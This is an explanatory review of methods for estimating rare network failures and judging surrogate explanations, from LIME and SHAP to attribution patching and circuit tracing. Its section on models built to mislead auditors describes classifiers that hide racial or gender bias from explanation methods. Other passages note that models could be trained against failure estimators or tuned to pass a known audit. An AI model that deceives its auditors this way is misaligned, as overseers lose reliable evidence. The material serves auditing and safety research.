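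When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than the new method. Overestimating a failure rate is usually safer than underestimating it, but QLD is not guaranteed to overestimate on another model. Some of the new method's estimates were far too low, and Parulekar and Liu traced these to the fitted distribution matching the true one poorly in the tails.

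### Outperforming sampling on random networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that the centre made outperforming random sampling its main goal in 2025. It reached that goal for one class of networks in May 2026. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method extends the Gaussian one by also tracking higher-order cumulants, which are zero for a Gaussian and measure how other distributions differ from one.

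For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, sampling was more accurate than the versions that tracked the most cumulants.

The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a unit's value exceeds 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With the same amount of computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The method's relative error was below 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, about 2 in a million.

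Wu and colleagues also proved that, to reach a given mean squared error, their fastest version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small target error. It averages the squared error over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for a particular network and can't supply the e in the transfer rule.

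Training makes the weights far from random, so the theorem no longer applies. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters. The centre would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on that model without running the model on samples.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out the longer-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Training could lower the estimate by making catastrophes rarer or by producing a model for which the estimate is wrong. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate on models trained to lower its estimates.

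## Judging a surrogate explanation offered as safety evidence

DeepPAC fits linear functions to a network's outputs to put an upper bound on how often the network can fail. Explanation methods fit similar functions to show people which inputs affected a prediction. An auditor might use such an explanation to check that a credit model does not use an applicant's race. How well the explanation supports that conclusion depends on how the method chose its sample inputs and what its accuracy score measures.

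### How LIME and KernelSHAP work

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains the prediction for one input x in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of x. For a table of numbers, LIME adds random noise to each value. For a text, it deletes words.
2. Run the network f on every copy.
3. Give each copy x′ a weight that falls with its distance from x, such as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ²). The number σ is the kernel width.
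4. Fit a linear function g that minimises the weighted sum of the squared gaps between f(x′) and g(x′), plus a penalty for every feature that g uses.

The coefficients of the surrogate g are the explanation. In a loan model, a large positive coefficient for income suggests that a higher income would raise this applicant's score.

KernelSHAP also minimises a weighted sum of squared gaps, but its copies keep some features of x and take the others from a background dataset. With M features, a copy that keeps k of them has the weight

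(M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k)).

With four features, KernelSHAP's weight is 0.25 for copies that keep one or three features and 0.125 for copies that keep two. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, LIME's weights are a rule of thumb, while KernelSHAP's come from game theory and guarantee that the coefficients have certain properties. For example, the coefficients add up to the difference between the network's output at x and its average output over the background data.

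### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

Suppose a network computes f(x) = x³ − x, and we want to explain its output at x = 0, where the true slope is −1. If the weighted copies of the input follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation s, the best-fitting line has slope 3s² − 1.

The usual fidelity score is R², which compares the surrogate's errors with the spread of the network's own outputs:

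R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between f and g) / (sum of squared gaps between f and its mean).

A score of 1 means a perfect match on the copies, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant. The table gives results for four values of s. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap.

| Spread of the copies, s | Slope of the explanation | R² | Typical error |
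|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 0.58 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.58 | 66 |

Depending on s, raising x appears to lower the output, leave it unchanged or raise it, even though each line is the best possible fit to its own copies. R² is also unreliable for comparing neighbourhoods. Between s = 1 and s = 3, the typical error becomes 27 times as large, but R² improves from 0.40 to 0.58 because the spread of the outputs grows even faster.

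Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how kernel width affects surrogate error on real data. For one model, a network with three hidden layers that classifies wines from 13 features, LIME's surrogate had a typical error of 0.064 at a width of 0.1, 0.262 at a width of 1 and 0.811 at a width of 4, on a probability scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting 0.5 would do better than the surrogate at a width of 4, since it could never be off by more than 0.5. LIME's default width, ¾√n for n features, is about 2.7 here and gave a typical error of 0.499. Shrestha and colleagues write that this default "cannot be regarded as truly local".

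A high R² reveals little about the worst error because it is based on an average. An R² of 0.96 means that the surrogate's root-mean-square error is a fifth of the outputs' standard deviation, but the error on one of 1,000 predictions could be more than 30 times the root-mean-square error.

### Why no explanation is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, each find the linear function with the smallest average loss over some distribution of altered inputs. The methods differ only in the distribution and the loss. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input and averages the gradients at the noisy copies. Integrated Gradients uses points on a straight line between the input and a reference input, such as one with every feature at zero.

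They also prove that no explanation is best on every neighbourhood. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear function achieves over the entire input space. Every linear explanation therefore has a loss of at least d at some input, and it fits badly on every neighbourhood that contains that input. If the network is linear, d is zero and the theorem imposes no restriction.

Despite the theorem, an explanation can be accurate throughout the region a safety claim covers, because the input where it fails may lie far outside that region. But a claim that an explanation is accurate is meaningless unless it names a region.

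Han and colleagues used several methods to explain 100 predictions of a linear model of life expectancy. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP and three other methods returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For f(x) = 3x at x = 2, the first group would return 3, the rate at which the output changes with x, and the second would return 6, the amount the output would fall if x went to zero. Both answers are correct, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge the effect of a small change in a feature.

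Replacing a feature with zero can also miss its effect. The function sin(πx) equals 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so replacing x = 1 with 0 gives the feature no importance, although the output reaches 1 at x = 0.5.

Another experiment altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important and measured how much a neural network's output changed. The change should be small if the explanation is good. When the researchers replaced the features with zero, the group of methods that includes LIME and KernelSHAP did best. When they added random noise, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. A developer could therefore make an explanation look good by choosing a test that alters inputs in a similar way to the explanation method.

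### Models built to mislead their auditors

The altered copies also make deliberate deception possible, because they often look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used race or gender to classify real records but applied an innocuous rule to inputs that looked like altered copies. They tested the classifiers on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants.

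For an openly biased classifier, LIME correctly ranked the sensitive feature first. For the simplest disguised classifiers, it ranked an innocuous feature first in every test case from two of the datasets and in about nine out of ten from the third. Changing LIME's kernel width did not expose the deception. KernelSHAP's explanations also hid the bias in most cases, though less reliably, and the classifiers disguised against KernelSHAP failed to match the openly biased rule on 9% to 25% of real records.

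Comparing decisions on real records would probably have exposed the trick, since those decisions still depended mainly on race or gender. A sound bound computed from the model itself would also resist it, because the bound covers every input in the region, realistic or not. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for LIME and SHAP against one known disguise, but a determined developer might still find another.

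### When attributions do no better than guessing

An explanation can mislead even if nobody intends it to. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods with two properties that the methods' designers regard as strengths. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output at x and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

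A model with one feature is enough to show the difficulty. With a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(0). Compare two models at x = 2:

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = 3·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1).

Two functions can both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at x = 2. A score that measures the total change from the baseline is then 2 for both. But raising x from 2 to 2.1 could raise the first function's output to 2.1 and lower the second's to 1.9, so the score doesn't show how the output changes near x = 2.

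Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near x and any score, some model has both, provided that the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for typical neural networks, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood. Models with the same score can therefore behave differently near x. Suppose an auditor uses the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has. If the auditor's rule correctly recognises the first behaviour at least 80% of the time for every model that has it, then it is right at most 20% of the time for some models with the second. In the worst case, the auditor could do equally well by ignoring the scores and guessing with a biased coin.

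Trained networks might avoid these worst cases, so the researchers also tested 10 networks on each of eight datasets, using 20 examples per network. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output responded to the feature at all, within 10% of the feature's range on either side. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on the three image datasets, where each feature was a single pixel. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but its results were too uneven to rely on without further checks.

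Running the network directly can answer some of these questions. Suppose an auditor wants to test whether a ten-pixel watermark can affect an output when each pixel may change by up to 0.05. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1 and some setting of the pixels changes the output by 0.01, then nearly every setting within 0.01 of it in each pixel must also change the output. These settings fill about 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 of the range for one pixel and 0.4¹⁰, or about one part in 10,000, of the range for ten. Roughly 20,000 random queries therefore have about a 90% chance of detecting the effect, and the test has no false positives. A 20-pixel watermark would need about 200 million queries for the same chance of detection.

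This test works because the Lipschitz constant rules out effects too narrow to find. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more broadly that users learn little from common explanations if the model could be almost any function, and that the explanations become informative once we assume the model is robust or simple. But the assumption has to suit the explanation. A Lipschitz constant is not enough to make SHAP or Integrated Gradients informative, because Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples can satisfy a Lipschitz bound. Limiting curvature to M makes the gradient informative, because no slope within a distance r of x can differ from its value at x by more than Mr.

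*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated. It also proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Some explanation methods appeal to Taylor's theorem for their authority. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, compares x with a root point x̃, usually one where the output is zero. The relevance of input i is

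(slope of f with respect to input i at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

The method applies this formula layer by layer, from output to input, and displays the results as a heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) found in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the choice of root points largely determines the explanation.

A single ReLU unit shows how freely the root point can be chosen. Let f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and x = (2, 1), so the output is 3. Every point on the line 2x₁ = x₂ gives an output of zero and can serve as the root point.

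| Root point | How it is chosen | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 1.6) | Closest point to x | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 1) | Change only inputs with positive weights | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | The origin | 4 | −1 |

Depending on the row, the second input appears to support the output, to be irrelevant, or to count against it. The two numbers in each row add up to 3, and any other pair that adds up to 3 corresponds to another point on the line.

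In a deep network, the procedure reduces to the network's gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point if the root points stay fixed under small changes of the input. If they move with the input, their rate of change also enters the formula, and a suitable choice of root points can produce any explanation.

The expansion is also valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, because of the kinks described earlier. None of the usual rules for choosing root points ensures this. Sixt and Landgraf tested four of them on a small random network with three layers and ten input values, using 1,000 random points. All four placed some root points outside the input's region, and for one rule only 38.7% of the root points even had the same gradient as the input.

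Sixt and Landgraf then trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects with 93% accuracy. They compared 1,000 heatmaps produced by one common rule. The heatmap for a wrong answer looked almost the same as the heatmap for the right one, because the rule barely depends on the network's later layers. Someone could retrain those layers to make the network answer "cube" for every sphere, and the heatmap would still highlight the sphere convincingly.

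### Surrogates that fit better

If a straight line fits poorly, a more flexible surrogate may fit better. Shrestha and colleagues modified LIME by drawing the copies directly from the neighbourhood of interest, a technique from an earlier method called LEMON, and by replacing the linear function with one that can bend at chosen points. Together, these changes reduced the average error by 64.8% compared with LIME. LEMON, which still uses a linear surrogate, reduced it by 47%, so most of the improvement came from better samples.

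In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) fitted a decision tree with smooth transitions between its branches to explain networks with four hidden layers, trained on eight tabular datasets.

| Dataset | R², linear LIME | R², ordinary tree | R², smooth tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
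| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| House prices in Ames, Iowa | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The smooth tree scored highest on seven of the eight datasets, but linear LIME scored clearly higher on the Ames prices. More flexibility can also make an explanation less repeatable. On images of digits, the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs was 0.98 for linear LIME and 0.82 for the smooth tree. A repeatable explanation can still be inaccurate. On the Californian prices, linear LIME's explanations had a similarity of 0.999 across runs, but the surrogate accounted for only 30% of the variation in the network's outputs.

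High fidelity can also mislead because the small part of a network's behaviour that a surrogate leaves out can include what makes the network better than a linear model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted one linear surrogate to the network over the whole dataset. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, but against the actual costs it scored only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data.

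This result counts against reading a faithful surrogate as evidence that the network has learned the right things, but not against using a surrogate to limit the network's outputs, because that use concerns what the network does and not whether it is right. Eshbaugh found a similar problem with Californian house prices. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both for middle-income areas and for high-income areas outside the training data, but its predictions were much worse than the network's in the middle-income areas and better in the high-income ones.

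### Searching for the region where an explanation holds

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, search for the largest box around x on which an existing explanation stays accurate. They define fidelity at a single input as 1 − |f(x) − g(x)| and require it to meet a threshold everywhere in the box, which is the worst-case requirement the transfer rule needs. Their program samples inputs from a box, enlarges the box if it finds no violation, shrinks it if it does, and repeats.

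In their synthetic test, the network's output near the origin is the sum of its d inputs, and the explanation gives each input a slope of 0.75 instead of 1. With a fidelity threshold of 0.75, the error may not exceed 0.25. At the corner of a box with half-width w, the errors from all the inputs add up to 0.25 × d × w, so the largest valid half-width is 1/d, which is 0.1 for ten inputs and 0.001 for a thousand. The same error in each slope therefore limits the explanation to a much smaller box when many inputs can change at once.

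With up to 10,000 queries per box, the program's three search strategies found widths within about 17% of the correct width for 10 to 1,000 inputs, but some were too large. For ten inputs, one strategy returned an average half-width of 0.117, and a box of that size has corners where the fidelity is only about 0.71.

The probability of such a mistake depends on F, the share of the box where fidelity is within a chosen tolerance of the worst. Q uniform samples have at least a 1 − e^(−QF) chance of including a point from that part of the box. For Q = 10,000, this lower bound is almost 100% if F is one in a thousand, but only about 1% if F is one in a million. Nobody knows F in advance. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities, which may not include the worst part of the box.

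Bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant or curvature also give a region where the explanation is proved to hold, without sampling. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, the explanation has a gradient of length a, and the two agree at x, then the error within a distance r of x is at most (L + a)r. For L = 4, a = 3 and a permitted error of 0.25, the explanation holds within about 0.036 of x. This bound applies whether or not the explanation has the correct slope. If the explanation is the tangent plane and the network's curvature is at most 20, the first-order Taylor bound extends the radius to √(2 × 0.25/20), or about 0.16.

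### Questions for a judge

Suppose a lender claims that changing one feature by up to 1 unit can never raise an applicant's score by more than 0.10. As evidence, the lender submits a LIME explanation with a coefficient of 0.01 for that feature and an R² of 0.96. A judge could ask four things:

1. Which region does the claim cover? The explanation should come from copies in that region. The claim is about changes of up to 1 unit, so copies spread over 3 units in every feature could give the wrong slope even with a good R².
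2. Which distribution produced the R²? The judge should ask for the score on real records as well as on altered copies. A large difference between the two could be a sign of a disguised model.
3. What is the worst error? The coefficient predicts a rise of 0.01, which leaves a margin of 0.09. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical error is already 0.1. The claim also compares two outputs, so the errors at both inputs count, and a proof would need the error to stay within 0.045 at every input in the region. Fresh random samples could support only a weaker claim about most inputs.
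4. Could the model's maker have gamed the result? A lender who knows the audit method in advance can train a model to pass it, and one who tries several methods and widths can submit the most flattering explanation. The judge should have the lender fix the model first, then choose the method and the test inputs independently. With access to the weights, the judge can skip the explanation and try to bound the change in the score directly.

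## Judging local approximations inside language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and scores every token that could come next. Methods such as LIME can explain the model from the outside by deleting words from its input, but many researchers approximate its internal calculations. They replace one part of the model, or that part's effect on the output, with something linear or easier to read. The transfer rule still applies, but with text it is harder to define a useful input region and to bound the error on it.

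### Why text is harder

Tokens are discrete, so a token in a prompt cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel in an image can. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Suppose the nearest embedding to that of "good" is that of "great", at a distance of 0.5. A bound that holds within 0.1 of "good" covers only that word. A region wide enough to contain "great" also contains vectors that belong to no word, and the bound has to hold there too. Running the model on every prompt instead is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens.

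Attention, the operation that moves information between positions, adds a second difficulty. It computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where the queries Q, keys K and values V are all linear functions of the same inputs, and d is the length of each key. The softmax turns the products of queries and keys into weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the values. Because the inputs multiply each other, the slope can grow without limit.

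Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021. For example, suppose three tokens have the single numbers 0, B and −B as embeddings, and the queries, keys and values equal the embeddings. The slope of the first position's output with respect to the first embedding is then (1 + 2B²)/3. This grows without limit as B increases, from 1 at B = 1 to 67 at B = 10 and 6,667 at B = 100.

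*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the sequence length is fixed and the inputs are bounded. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) collects several such local bounds and notes that they grow with sequence length and input size. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound that depends on how the attention weights are spread over the tokens. Many models rescale each vector before attention, which keeps its size bounded, but a bound for the whole model still has to combine the constants of all its layers.

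Some steps in a language model also change its output abruptly, and a Taylor expansion on one side of such a jump gives no information about the other side. If "yes" scores 4.01 and "no" scores 4.00, a change of 0.02 in one score can reverse the model's answer, and the model then generates every later token from different text. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and a small change in the router's scores can send the token to a different one.

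### Attribution patching

Activations, the numbers passed between a model's components, vary continuously even though tokens do not. Activation patching uses them to find which components produce a behaviour. A researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", replaces one component's activation with its value on "City: Beijing, Country:", and records how much the probability of "Spain" changes.

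Each replacement needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a model with 70 billion parameters reading 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. Let a be the activation on the first prompt, a + δ its value on the second, and M the output measure. The true effect and the estimate are

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a) and Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

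Attribution patching uses a first-order Taylor expansion in the activation to estimate the effect of patching each component. It covers all components with two forward runs and one backward pass. To test the estimates, researchers patch the highest-ranked components directly, which exposes any that the method overrated. Components that it underrated are harder to find, but they matter for safety because a claim that only certain components produce a behaviour implies that the others do not.

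Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such false negatives, one of which is saturated attention. When only one key changes, the attention weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is nearly flat at both ends. If patching moves z from 8 to −2, the gradient predicts that the weight falls by 0.003, but it actually falls by 0.88. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra runs of the model.

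The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the second effect is −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

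Both repairs can still miss effects, so the researchers also patch random subsets of the lower-ranked components and compute an upper confidence limit on the largest missed effect. The limit is a probabilistic guarantee for the chosen prompts. It assumes that effects roughly add up when several components change together and that the measurements are roughly normally distributed.

### Adding the curvature

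Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of attribution patching into two parts:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian of M with respect to the activation. If T limits how fast the Hessian changes along the path from a to a + δ, the remainder is at most ⅙T‖δ‖³, the same form as in the second-order bound on a network's output. The curvature term needs only the product of H with δ, which software can compute with one extra backward pass without storing H.

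The ratio of the curvature term to the estimate, |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|), also serves as a warning score. On a model with 410 million parameters, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Just over a third of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, attribution patching ranked one attention head 27th when its true rank was 7th. That head had a score of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

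The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes sentences like "Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One curvature correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
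| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In the last row, δ is so large that the quadratic overshoots and the correction makes the estimate worse. Dividing the path into K steps and re-expanding at each one reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². Five steps brought the error below its original level, but on the factual task even five steps left most of the error.

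The cubic bound would be sound if the value of T were proved, but Zhang and Wang estimate T from Hessians at three points on the path. The resulting bound held in 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It is a useful error estimate, but because it sometimes fails, it cannot serve as e in the transfer rule.

### How far steering stays linear

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple α of a fixed vector to its activations, for example to make its answers less flattering. Researchers often describe the vector as a concept, which implies that doubling α should double the amount of that concept. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to calculate how far this description holds.

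Let g, c and t be the first, second and third derivatives of the model's loss along the vector. Up to third order, the change in loss is

gα + ½cα² + ⅙tα³.

The proposed safe push is the α at which the sizes of the second and third terms add up to a chosen fraction of the first (half by default). For g = 2, c = 2 and t = 12, this gives α = 0.5, where the first term is 1.00 and the other two are 0.25 each.

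The post's author warns that the formula does not bound the terms after the third. Without a bound on the fourth derivative along the whole push, the calculation can suggest where to trust the approximation but cannot certify that it is accurate there. The spacecraft controller's extrapolated remainder has the same limitation.

In tests on eight models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between the calculated radius and the measured one ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. The tests used 120 inputs per model and seven ways of finding vectors. At a multiplier of 1, a common choice, the linear description failed on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method.

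A push larger than the radius can still work. In a test of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, a standard fixed push of 3.1 to 53.7 times the calculated radius, depending on the chosen fraction, succeeded while keeping the model's other abilities above a required level. Pushes limited to the radius removed less of the knowledge and took the other abilities below that level. The radius therefore indicates when a linear explanation of steering is plausible, but the effects of steering, including harmful ones, have to be measured separately.

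### An exact linear map at one prompt

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) rewrites a language model's calculation on one prompt as a set of matrices, one for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the vector from which the model predicts the next token, with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. The method works on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

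The approximation freezes every nonlinear factor at its value on that prompt. The attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the gates in the activation functions all become constants, and only multiplication and addition remain. For example, the activation function Swish is x multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 2 the second factor is 0.881, so the frozen version is the line 0.881x.

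| Input | Swish | Frozen line | Tangent at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

The frozen line is exact at 2, but its slope is 0.881 and the true slope is 1.091, so near 2 it is a worse approximation than the tangent. Unlike a ReLU network's linear function, which is exact throughout a linear region, the frozen one is exact only at the prompt used to compute it. Golden states that it fails in the surrounding neighbourhood and has to be recomputed for every sequence.

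The matrices can still be informative about a single prediction. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that their strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most", which was the model's prediction. But the accuracy of 10⁻⁶ gives no information about the next prompt, because almost any function can be written as a matrix times its input at one chosen point.

### Replacement models and their error terms

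*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of a language model with a trained surrogate that people can interpret more easily. A language model alternates between attention layers and MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that process each position separately. The surrogate, called a cross-layer transcoder, approximates the MLPs using millions of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a number that ends in 6.

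The researchers built transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, training them to minimise the squared error at every layer plus a penalty for active features.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the largest transcoder replaced its MLPs, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident, so the share may differ on ordinary text.

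To study one prompt, the researchers build a more accurate version. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors, as Golden does, and add the difference between each MLP's output and its reconstruction as a constant error term. The outputs then match the original model's exactly on that prompt, by construction. The researchers use this version to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The error terms appear in the graph as unexplained inputs.

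An error term is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's output on one prompt, and it does not bound the difference on other prompts. If the MLP outputs 5.0 and the transcoder outputs 4.2, the error term is +0.8. On another prompt, the MLP might output 3.0 and the transcoder 4.0. Adding the old error term would then give 4.8, which is further from 3.0 than the transcoder's output alone.

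Ameisen and colleagues therefore test the graphs by changing features inside the original model. On the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The suppression had changed the path for the last digit but left the size estimate mostly intact.

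Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The researchers also made the same change in the replacement model and the original and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the response.

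The checks on individual graphs are coarser than the graphs' predictions. The researchers usually changed several related features together, kept the attention weights fixed, and reported the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. Such checks can confirm that a mechanism exists but not that the graph includes everything that matters.

Two failures of attribution graphs bear directly on safety. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through the frozen attention weights. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term, so the researchers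 couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. A safety argument most needs explanations for unusual inputs like this, but the transcoder is likely to be least accurate on them.

Other groups have since applied the method to open models. The software library described in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal the steps a model took internally".

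### Polynomials for single layers

A transcoder requires a long training run. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, calculate a surrogate for an MLP with one hidden layer directly from its weights. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or a mixture of several, and derive the polynomial with the smallest average squared error. For a linear surrogate βx + α of a function f with a single input, this gives

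β = Cov(f(x), x) / Var(x) and α = E[f(x)] − βE[x],

where E is the average over the inputs.

Take a single ReLU unit whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best line is 0.5x + 0.399, which accounts for 73% of the variance of the unit's output. The best quadratic is

0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x²,

which accounts for 97% and has a typical error of 0.11. At x = 4, however, its error is 1.39, and it keeps growing further out. Inputs beyond 4 in either direction have a probability of about 6 in 100,000, so they barely affect the average. The closed formula is exact about the average error under the assumed distribution but provides no bound on the worst case.

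On networks that classify handwritten digits, the quadratics accounted for more than 95% of the variance in the outputs. Belrose and Rigg also used the linear surrogates to predict a weakness. When they removed four of the 784 directions from every test image, the original network's accuracy fell below 50%. This test confirmed the prediction on the original network, so they did not need a bound on the surrogate's error.

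For models with tens of thousands of values per layer, the method can practically handle polynomials of degree 2 at most. Even for digit images, the exact quadratic solution for a mixture of Gaussians would have required a table with about 95 billion entries, so Belrose and Rigg started from a simpler solution and refined it on samples. They leave transformers to future work, and language-model activations may not fit the Gaussian assumption.

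### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a model to prove a lower limit on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so running them all gives each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

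The models give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. A number that is larger than another by 1 gets about 3.4 times as much attention. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest, so a small disturbance could change the answer.

A proof can use this explanation to avoid running every input, but it has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, including these three:

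| Strategy | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's paths and check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how each path works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It proves that the failure rate is at most 4.7%, without the confidence level that a sampling estimate needs. But this limit applies to the inputs as a whole, so nearly 800,000 answers could still be wrong, and the proof doesn't identify which ones.

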